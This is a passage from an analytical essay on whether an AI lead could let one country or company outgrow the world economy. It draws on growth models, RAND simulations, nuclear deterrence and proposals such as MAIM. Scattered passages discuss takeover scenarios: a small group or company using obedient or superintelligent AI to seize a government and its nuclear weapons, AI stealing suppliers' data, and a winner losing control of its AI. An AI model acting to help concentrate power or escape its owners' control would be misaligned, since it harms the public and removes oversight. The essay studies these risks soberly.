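In this example, the follower needs ten months to reach an output of 60 and stays ten months behind throughout. The leader's share still rises because growth is speeding up, so output multiplies by a larger factor in each ten-month period. Davidson gives a slower example, in which a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years contain seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

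In Forethought's 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill apply similar reasoning to military power. They discuss whether twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. This assumes that a larger economy is also more advanced, but China's economy was larger and less advanced than Britain's when China lost the Opium War. Size would be a better guide to military power if any country could turn output into equally good AI workers, though a large country could still be behind in AI.

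Estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow vary widely. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry to argue that output could double roughly every year. *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* puts the shortest possible doubling time at four to eight months. A model from RAND, an American research organization, gives a much lower estimate, in which AI able to replace human workers would add an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to growth, compared with AI that only assists them. If the United States alone had the more capable kind, it would need about 30 years to go from a quarter of world output to half.

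### Why half is the threshold

The country with the largest economy can still lose share if the other countries trade with each other. Suppose the leader has an output of 25 and five other countries have 15 each. If all six grow separately, with $k$ still at 0.01, the leader has 56% of total output after 3.5 years and 85% after 3.9. But if the other five trade so freely that they grow as one economy of 75, the leader's share falls to 10% after one year and about 1% after 1.3.

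In this model, whichever side starts with more than half outgrows the other. A leader above 50% can therefore refuse to trade and still increase its share, which gives it a strong bargaining position. A leader with 25% can't credibly threaten to do the same, because its share would shrink if it refused to trade. Davidson doubts that such a leader could bargain its way to a majority, and notes that the United States hasn't done so in the past hundred years.

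The United States and its allies may already produce more than half of world output. Forethought adds up 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. The total is 50.5%, so it would fall below half without Australia. At purchasing power parity, the Group of Seven has only 28.3% of world output.

The lead of a bloc with such a narrow majority would also grow slowly. If it starts with 50.5% against 49.5%, total output must grow about twentyfold before its share reaches 60%. The other side would have plenty of time to recruit a member or two.

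### Would AI lift one country above half?

Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly pass 50% of world GDP by itself, citing industrial Britain as a precedent. Britain's share rose eightfold, and he says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

Davidson multiplies the ratio of a country's output to the rest of the world's by eight, because multiplying the American share itself by eight would give an impossible 200%. The United States now produces one unit for every three produced elsewhere. Eight times that ratio is 8 to 3, which would give the United States 8/11 of the total, or about 73%. For China, he starts from a ratio of 1 to 4 and gets two thirds.

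The eightfold figure depends on a very early starting date. Davidson's footnote measures Britain's rise from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and more than half of that period came before the Industrial Revolution. Maddison's estimates also give about an eightfold rise from 1500 to 1870. With later starting dates, the rise is much smaller:

| Starting year | Rise in Britain's share by 1870 | United States, starting from 25% | United States, starting from 14.6% |
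|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 8 times | 73% | 58% |
| 1600 | 5 times | 63% | 46% |
| 1700 | 3 times | 50% | 34% |
| 1820 | 1.75 times | 37% | 23% |

The last column uses the American share at PPP because Maddison measured Britain's share that way. Davidson's 25% for the United States is at market exchange rates, while his 20% for China is close to its PPP share and above its share at market rates. He therefore starts each country from the higher of its two figures.

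Measuring Britain's rise from 1700 seems fairer than measuring it from 1500, since that still allows six decades for the beginnings of industry. A threefold rise like Britain's after 1700 would bring the United States exactly to the threshold at market rates but leave it far short at PPP. Britain's rise also took 170 years and came partly from population growth. AI might have a larger effect than steam and cotton mills did, but the evidence for that has to come from AI rather than from Britain's record.

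### The cost of going it alone

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could build replacements for those machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterward. It would regain its old level of output in about 19 months if output doubled every year, or in 11 days if output doubled every week. He thinks gradual separation is more likely than a sudden break.

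This reply works only if both sides lose about the same proportion of their output. If the leader's output falls by two-thirds, from 60 to 20, while everyone else's falls by half, from 40 to 20, the leader no longer has a majority. A leader that relied on a few foreign suppliers for its chips might well lose a larger proportion than the others.

Davidson takes diffusion more seriously. Japan and China grew fast in the twentieth century partly by copying technology, and copying is already common in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing time, and Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of a model they rent.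 They might even steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a rival that can steal weights may always be able to catch up, if it has the skill to use and improve them.

A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. Each sale makes the seller richer but also helps the buyer's country learn about the technology. The seller has no reason to take that into account, so the government would have to ban the sale or charge for the lost secrecy. American policy mostly encourages such sales, since the White House wants to establish dominance "through technology exports". But Binder reports that the American government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, days after its release because of its hacking abilities.

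Sales abroad are even more tempting because most of the world's people and machines are outside the United States, and abundant American AI workers would earn the most by directing them. Davidson gives the example of American AI showing German workers how to build better robots in existing German factories. Those robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. A single American AI company might keep most of the profit, but if several competed, German manufacturers could get much of it.

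Davidson sees two ways the necessary effort might come about. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and control trade. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

### Would copying speed up too?

Kokotajlo disagreed that a leader would need such an effort. As in his 2019 argument, he said that leaks and copying happen at human speed. If AI made one country's progress 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still need about as long as before to reverse-engineer its products. He also expected spying to decline, because no human employees would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a workforce of AI systems in a data center.

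Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as well as invention. Imitators start with clues, such as a product or a public demonstration, so he found it hard to see why AI would help them less than it helps inventors. He agreed that spying would decline but thought it accounted for little diffusion compared with selling and publishing.

The two were imagining different followers. Davidson assumed that Germany, for instance, would have powerful AI of its own or could rent it, while Kokotajlo assumed that only the leader had superintelligence. Suppose copying a product takes a year without AI, and the leader is progressing 100 times faster than people used to:

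| Follower's AI | Time to copy the product | Leader's progress meanwhile, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 100 years |
| Makes copying 20 times faster | 18 days | 5 years |
| Makes copying 100 times faster | under 4 days | 1 year |

Kokotajlo accepted that diffusion might speed up almost a hundredfold if many countries had superintelligent workers, but he didn't expect those countries to have any in time. Based on *AI 2027*, a scenario he had co-written, he estimated that AI six months behind the leader's might do research about 100 times more slowly. Davidson agreed that a gap like this could leave Germany unable to keep up using Chinese AI. But he expected the burst of software progress to run out, after which others would get AI about as good as the leader's. They could then catch up if building up factories and robots still took many years.

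Kokotajlo thought the two stages would overlap. By the time rivals had comparable AI, the leader might own more than half of the physical capital that mattered for further growth. He suggested that a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead and no war or embargo. He considered a case in which Israel had 5% of the world's compute and the United States had over ten times as much, and conceded that the United States would catch up quickly. He then changed the case so that Israel had superintelligence and the United States was six months away from it.

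Davidson also pointed out that companies like ASML could refuse to deal with the leader and wait six months for the next AI developer. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligent AI could steal their data, buy them, or pay their suppliers to work for its owner. Davidson doubted that this would be quick, since ASML's factories contain years of its suppliers' output and some of its knowledge exists only in employees' heads. He found it more convincing that a leader might sabotage its rivals' AI for years, because suppliers would then have nobody else to wait for.

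Much of this depends on who can use the best AI. Davidson's objection is strong if American companies keep selling it around the world. If one project keeps it private and stays far ahead, Kokotajlo is probably right that ordinary copying would come too late.

### Allies who might be next

After a bloc outgrows the rest of the world, a majority within it could outgrow the other members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Twenty-six of the 51 can then outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the first bloc.

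He offers several replies. People sometimes take such risks, for example when they join coups. A bloc might share an ideology that no smaller group within it could replace, or use AI to make a binding promise never to split. A single country has less to fear, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. He finds the replies about ideology and government most convincing.

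The worry is more serious for the bloc of American allies than in the even split of 100 people. The United States has 25 of the bloc's 50.5 percentage points, so after the bloc had outgrown everyone else, the Americans would need only one small partner to outweigh the rest of the bloc. With Australia, they would have 26.5 points against 24. European governments would have to trust the United States not to do this, perhaps for a very long time.

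Davidson suggests that a leader could make its position permanent by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If countries claimed the rest in proportion to their output, a country with 60% of world output would get 60%, and shares would stay the same. But a leader that had temporarily reached 90% could claim 90% of the solar system's resources before others caught up. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought discusses how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, and whether that could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. Rocket launches are still a tiny part of the world economy, so a 99% share of launch capacity is weak evidence of how much energy or material anyone could collect.

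### One company against the world

Davidson also considers whether a company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before its rivals do and then buying most of the available compute. Once AI did far more thinking than people, a company with that monopoly would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labor.

It would still need machines and buildings. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual output, which is far more than any company could buy. Instead, he imagines that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital that can reproduce itself and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $1 trillion × 2⁹, or $512 trillion. The published estimates of doubling times give much smaller results:

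| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 4 months | $4.8 trillion | 2.9 years |
| 8 months | $2.2 trillion | 5.8 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely, since he expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI. He later added a note saying that he should have considered a later moment. The company would have to overtake the world by the time its rivals' AI caught up, and they might not catch up until AI had finished improving its own software. By then the company would have much better AI than at the start, and would have had more time to experiment with robots. This made the scenario more plausible to him, though he still thought it unlikely.

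In the most plausible version he could find, the leader had a six-month lead and started with about $250 billion of capital. To reach $400 trillion in those six months, that capital would have to double every 17 days on average. He thought it might double about once a month at first, then faster.

A company would find it easier than a country to avoid sales that helped its rivals, because one management makes all the decisions. But it would be building an industrial base larger than its own government's, which would give the government strong reasons to intervene. Standard Oil could not resist a much milder intervention in 1911, when the US government broke it up.

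### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models a leader and a follower without assuming that the larger one always wins. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy keeps widening its lead until the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter, barring a large outside shock. The term describes an economic capacity, which a leader could have without being able to coerce anyone.

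The model follows the gaps between the two blocs in four things:

- the quality of their AI, $\Delta x$
- how widely they use it, $\Delta z$
- the hardware available to run it, $\Delta h$
- their other machines and buildings, $\Delta\kappa$, when these adjust slowly

The gaps are differences between logarithms, so a gap of zero means that the blocs are equal. The leader begins with a head start that fades after 3 to 24 months. If there is enough hardware, two equations then decide what happens to the gaps:

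$$\dot{\Delta x} = \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta z \qquad \dot{\Delta z} = \lambda_z\,\Delta z + \rho\,\Delta x$$

A dot means the rate of change per year. If $\lambda$ is negative, a gap tends to close by itself, for instance because the follower copies the leader. If $\lambda_x$ is positive, better AI speeds up AI research so much that the quality gap widens by itself, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. $\beta$ is how much developers learn from the use of their AI, and $\rho$ is how much the use of an AI increases when its quality improves.

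The gaps close only if $\lambda_x + \lambda_z$ is negative and $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ is larger than $\beta\rho$. Suppose both $\lambda$s are −0.2, so that their product is 0.04 and each gap would halve in about three and a half years on its own. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps close. If both are 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the gaps keep widening, although neither would widen on its own.

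Sytsma divides the possibilities into four cases:

| | Enough hardware | Hardware limits the use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | Learning from use can widen the gap, and income differences follow quickly | The gap widens if the leader's extra income buys hardware fast enough |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same feedback operates, but income differences take longer to appear | Income, hardware, use and quality can reinforce each other with delays |

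A leader can increase its lead over a follower even when hardware is scarce, because a richer leader can buy more chips, use more AI, learn from that use and become richer still. Slow investment delays this process but usually doesn't reverse it.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. He labels an outcome "DEA-100" if the leader's income per person reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes per person, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster each year to reach that ratio. With equal populations, the leader would then produce about 99% of their combined output.

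About 51% of the simulations reached DEA-100, and in 21% the gap was closing. The other 28% were on a diverging path, but the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but didn't change how often gaps closed. When capital adjusted quickly, 46% of simulations reached DEA-100 with a three-month head start and 62% with a 24-month one, while about a fifth converged in either case.

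Of the 2,024 DEA-100 outcomes, 1,942 (96%) involved an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the remaining 82, and learning from use drove the other two. The outcomes with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and the rest usually took longer.

These percentages depend on the chosen range of $\lambda_x$, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which built an intelligence explosion into about five eighths of the simulations. Roughly 78% of those reached DEA-100, compared with about 5% of the rest. If an intelligence explosion is unlikely, then reaching DEA-100 is far less likely than the 51% suggests. The upper end of the range also rests on an unmeasured assumption that a quarter of the leader's software speedup survives copying by others.

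### Acting early or late

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich per person. One policy, full-stack denial, combines controls on advanced chips with measures to slow the leader's research and construction of hardware. The other, ecosystem containment, tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the percentage of DEA-100 outcomes that each policy prevented within 20 years:

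| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion, full-stack denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Intelligence explosion, ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| No explosion, full-stack denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| No explosion, ecosystem containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

During an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if the follower began early, but its success fell quickly as the gap grew. Sytsma concludes that when a follower acts may matter more than how forcefully, which fits the explosion cases better than the others. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial. Those figures come from only about 80 simulations, though.

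The follower would also need the means to carry out these policies. To deny chips to a country five times as rich, it would have to control something that country can't make or buy elsewhere. The United States can restrict chip sales to China partly because it and its allies lead in making them, but a follower might not have that advantage over the leader.

### Why no single share settles the outcome

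In Sytsma's model, two leaders with the same share can be heading in opposite directions, which is a problem for every share that writers have used as a benchmark for dominance. Suppose each leader produces 60% of the combined output of itself and one rival bloc. If copying halves the logarithmic gap between the first leader's output and its rival's every five years, that leader's share falls to about 53% after ten years. If feedback doubles the second leader's gap every five years, its share rises to about 84% over the same period.

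A leader five times as rich as a follower with the same population has 83% of their combined output, far above Davidson's threshold. Yet in the simulations without an intelligence explosion, strong denial at that stage still usually prevented a hundredfold gap.

Davidson's 50% threshold also depends on feedback, because it assumes that $k$ is the same for everyone. If copying made the follower's $k$ twice the leader's, the leader would need more than two thirds of total output to pull away. If secrecy left the follower with half the leader's $k$, a leader with just over a third could pull away. The threshold can therefore be anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on how well the leader keeps its technology to itself.

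Shares are still useful because they indicate what a leader can buy or build now, and in Davidson's model they set the leader's starting growth rate. Sytsma acknowledges that the 100-fold benchmark is itself a threshold, but he uses it only to sort outcomes by severity. His model also leaves out alliances and keeps the strength of copying constant. He notes that if followers caught up faster the further they fell behind, the gap could become very large but stay limited instead of widening forever.

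Sytsma recommends watching how quickly countries put AI to use, how much of the resulting income they invest in hardware, and how much their AI improves through use. These would be better warning signs than a share of GDP, but they are much harder to measure. He found no historical data on how strongly use improves AI or how strongly better AI affects its use, and he let each strength vary from zero to one.

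## Does nuclear deterrence limit what an economic lead can buy?

A country that outgrew the rest of the world would still face rivals whose nuclear weapons could destroy its cities. Davidson's growth model leaves this out, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told him it was a serious omission. In Winter-Levy's view, nuclear weapons broke the link between the size of a country's economy and its ability to impose its will on others.

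### Second strikes and mutual assured destruction

Second-strike capability is a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate with devastating force. When two rivals both have it, neither can attack without being devastated in return, a situation strategists call mutual assured destruction (MAD). Second-strike capability depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, so a country with 100 warheads on hidden submarines might have it while one with 5,000 warheads at three known airfields might not.

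Britain relies entirely on submarines to protect its nuclear weapons. Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks, and the United States combines submarines and bombers with missiles in hardened silos.

None of the four precedents involved a rival with a second-strike capability. The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 did not create mutual assured destruction (MAD), because the Soviet Union still lacked forces that could survive an attack and reach American cities. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) dates MAD from the late 1950s.

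### Economic size and the balance of nerves

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, argue that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves." The advantage goes to the side that cares more about the outcome and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. A richer country can still pressure a nuclear-armed rival over lesser matters, but it risks nuclear war if it threatens the rival's territory or the survival of its government.

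The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, which gives them 99.9% of the three countries' combined output. Yet the United States has limited influence over Russia and has had little success in coercing North Korea.

The figure of 15 uses market exchange rates, and at purchasing power parity the American economy is only about four times as large as Russia's. Nuclear weapons explain only part of North Korea's independence. It resisted American pressure before its first nuclear test in 2006, partly because it had artillery within range of Seoul and an ally in China. Still, these examples show that an enormous economic advantage doesn't guarantee control.

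Winter-Levy also cites the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s. He thinks the United States chose not to exploit it, for political and ethical reasons. This is weaker evidence, because the United States probably lacked the means to exploit it anyway.

### How good would a first strike have to be?

An attacker could try to stop a rival's second strike by destroying its weapons, cutting its leaders off from their forces or shooting down whatever it launched. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to help with all of these. They think the hardest step is getting close to certainty of success, because the attacker would have to deal with every submarine, truck and silo at nearly the same moment and couldn't rehearse against the real targets.

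The defender can cheaply add uncertainty, for instance with decoys or netting over roads. Cutting off its leaders might not prevent retaliation either. For example, British submarines carry a sealed letter with orders for the commander, which may be to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country.

*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), a summary of the interview, gives the example of a 95% effective first strike. It would still be a gamble, because the surviving 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal (for example, 15 warheads out of 300) could do enormous damage.

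The chance of destroying everything is also far lower than the chance of destroying any one target. If an attacker destroys each of $n$ targets with probability $p$, and the results are independent, it destroys them all with probability $p^n$:

| Chance of destroying each target | 20 targets | 100 targets | 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 0.00002% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

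Real results would not be independent, since one wrong assumption about the defender could leave many weapons intact. A single failure could also be disastrous, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

Some strategists think a first strike can be useful without being perfect. Under an approach called damage limitation, which has long been American policy, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A strike that is 95% effective would then be quite useful, and the ability to carry one out would make American threats more believable. Most academics who study the subject disagree and think even a small surviving force is enough to deter. Winter-Levy thinks how much damage a country would accept is a political question. If he is right, two leaders with identical arsenals could have different amounts of power because one would tolerate losses that the other would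 not.

### Could a large AI lead undo deterrence?

Davidson accepted that he had overlooked nuclear deterrence. But he replied that a country with such a large economic advantage would also gain a large technological one, which would probably let it remove its rivals' second-strike capability at some point. He admitted this was more speculative than the rest of his argument. Another participant in the discussion expected the leader to move much of its industry into space, where a nuclear attack on Earth could not reach it, though this would do little to protect people still living in American cities.

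Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the opposing case in terms of cost. He thinks deterrence has lasted because the systems needed to defeat it are too expensive to build at scale, not because they are physically impossible. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker and can't keep up. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage.

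That example requires a hundredfold fall in cost, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The defender would still be at a disadvantage if it needed several interceptors for each missile or wasted some on decoys.

Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold fall comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%. If AI made all of that work free, 31–51% of their costs would remain, so total spending would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. He argues this is possible, since some components that sell for over $100,000 contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of materials.

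For Pimpale, the hardest step is thus making the necessary systems cheap enough, while for Winter-Levy and Lalwani it is knowing that the systems would work. Lower costs only partly help with the second problem. A country could buy more sensors and interceptors to leave less to chance, but it still couldn't test them against a real retaliation.

How much nuclear deterrence limits the leader depends largely on whether its technology improves faster than its rivals can adapt. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, but never good enough for a disarming strike. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a more sudden hypothetical lead, in which the United States gets a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relies on bombers. Both sides would then have been much more tempted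 to strike first.

AI could produce breaks of that kind. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and the last of twelve new American missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. They don't predict this, and they stress that nobody has good measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

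A country that used AI to analyze data it already collected might improve quickly without its rivals noticing. Rivals could see the large satellite and interceptor systems in Pimpale's scenario for years before they were ready, but a rival without comparable AI might be unable to afford a response.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case if AI improves over many years. Their case is weaker for a takeoff lasting months, as they acknowledge, although armed forces would still need time to build, test and learn to trust anything new.

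### Acting before the lead matures

A rival that expects to lose its ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike has a reason to attack before that happens. Pruet and colleagues argue that this reason is weak if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, because the trailing country would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, attacking might seem less dangerous than waiting.

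A rough formula shows what the trailing country has to weigh. It has reason to attack if

$$q\,p\,L > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the leader will otherwise dominate it, $L$ is what it would lose, $q$ is the chance that an attack would prevent this, and $C$ is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. If $L$ is 100, $C$ is 30 and $q$ is 60%, an attack makes sense once $p$ exceeds 50%.

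Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to find $q$ high and $C$ low. They argue that sabotaging an AI project is fairly easy, by methods ranging from covert hacking to attacks on data centers, so any country that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence should expect others to disable its project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they recommend building data centers far from cities, making clear which actions would provoke which responses, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary AI service by mistake.

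Under MAD, a government retaliates after an attack, but under MAIM it has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the threat is fully visible. It could easily act too late, or against a harmless project. The leader's nuclear weapons would also discourage open attacks on its data centers. Israel attacked Iraq's nuclear program in 1981 and the United States attacked Iran's in 2025, but neither target had nuclear weapons. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not. Covert sabotage of an AI leader therefore seems more likely than bombing.

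*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind racing are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But on those assumptions $p$ is high, so China would have good reason to risk a war to stop an American project. The United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't know what was at stake, which contradicts the second assumption; if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely for one so large; or if China thought it could win the race, which would mean a close race with little time for safety.

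They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. The payoffs to one country might look like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

The payoffs above are the paper's numbers, arranged to fit its description. On the usual reading of its printed table, the 2 and the 0 are swapped, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. With the payoffs above, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, it would need to think that chance was more than 50%, and if winning were worth more than 10, it would race regardless. The argument therefore depends on winning being bad even for the winner. Katzke and Futerman give two reasons to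 think so: the winner might lose control of its AI, or a few people might use the AI to take control of the country.

*Demonstrating Restraint* focuses on lowering $p$. A rival might attack because it fears domination, even if domination is technically impossible. For the fear to come true, a decisive advantage has to be possible, the United States has to be on track to get one, and the United States has to want to use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. Reassurance could prevent a war without completely convincing the rival. If the rival puts each of these conditions at 80%, $p$ is 51%, just enough for an attack in the example above. If American reassurances cut the last figure to 60%, $p$ falls to 38% and the attack no longer makes sense.

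Making a believable promise would still be difficult, because a promise made today may mean little once AI has made the country far more powerful, and a later president may have different aims. Making a large sacrifice up front proves little, because an aggressive country would also do so to avoid being attacked while it was vulnerable. The paper suggests that penalties for breaking the promise could work better. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The paper acknowledges that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

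The three proposals start from different premises:

| | Would AI give a decisive advantage? | What would prevent a war? |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | It could | Each side can sabotage the other's project |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | Assumed, to test the case for racing | A verified agreement not to build superintelligence |
| *Demonstrating Restraint* | Uncertain, but rivals may fear it | The leader limits what it can do with its advantage |

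All of them treat the period before a lead matures as dangerous. Anyone who forecasts that a leader's share will keep growing for ten years therefore has to explain why its rivals would allow that growth.

### Which older benchmarks still apply?

A benchmark from before 1949 can indicate what a leader could build, buy or offer to its allies, but not how much control it would have over a country with a secure second strike. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a middle outcome, "subnuclear dominance", in which AI lets a country overpower others in many ways without upsetting nuclear deterrence. Older precedents may be useful for judging that kind of influence.

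If an AI lead did remove a rival's second-strike capability, the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 would probably understate the leader's power, because a nuclear-armed AI leader today could have thousands of weapons and reliable missiles.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so the older comparisons apply better to everyone else. Britain could force terms on China in 1842 without risking London, and an AI leader could treat a country without nuclear weapons similarly. Some of these countries, such as Japan and Germany, have a nuclear-armed ally, but their safety depends on whether that ally would risk its own cities for them. Even against an opponent without nuclear weapons, a technological lead may not bring lasting control, as the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan showed.

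A company has no second-strike capability of its own. Its home government's nuclear weapons may protect its data centers from foreign attack, but foreign governments may also see the company as part of that state. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that Chinese military researchers regarded the work of Google DeepMind, a private AI developer, as an extension of American power. A company could therefore provoke preventive action against its home country even if it does not work for the government.

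Nuclear weapons are also of little use to a government against a company on its own territory, so the government would need the ordinary legal powers that worked against Standard Oil. Katzke and Futerman worry that whoever controlled a superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. If a company took over a nuclear-armed government in such a coup, it would get the nuclear weapons too.

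## Which precedent fits which AI lead of 2026?

Which precedent fits depends on the kind of AI lead. No company or country is known to have anything in AI like the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. In late 2026 the best public model stays ahead for days or weeks, and models that anyone can download are about three months behind. But the United States has a larger share of the world's AI compute than Britain had of the world's coal and iron around 1860.

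| What the leader has | Historical figure | Closest AI figure | Date of AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability no one else has | Atomic bomb: 49 months | Top public model before a rival roughly tied it: 8 days | November 2026 |
| Time ahead of followers | Britain over Germany in industry per head, 1860: about 70 years | Closed models over the best open-weight model: 93 days | December 3, 2026 |
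| A country's share of a key industry | Britain, coal and iron, around 1860: about 50%; United States, manufacturing, 1953: about 45% | United States, new AI compute: 78% | First half of 2026 |
| A country's share of accumulated assets | United States, wealth, 1948: about 50% (a guess) | AI compute delivered since 2022: United States 72%, China about 10% | October 2026 |
| A company's share of a market | Standard Oil, American refining, around 1880: about 90% | Google, ownership of AI compute: about 25% | End of 2025 |
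| A supplier's share | Standard Oil, 1911: about 64% | Nvidia, chips in the world's AI compute: over 60% | Published 2026 |

### The bomb and the best model

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic held first place alone for about eight days, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied Fable 5.2 on the index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). On a different index, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, OpenAI's model was still second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

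First place was no more secure in October, when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared it and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was slightly behind, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The order also depends on the task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. This makes an AI lead harder to date than the nuclear monopoly, since a country either had a working bomb or didn't.

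The bomb is easier to compare with a single achievement that no one else has managed. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that its AI had found, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

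The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, even with spies. A mathematical proof should be faster to repeat, because it requires no scarce material like plutonium. Still, two companies published refutations of the same famous hypothesis in the same month, which suggests that their best models were close in mathematics.

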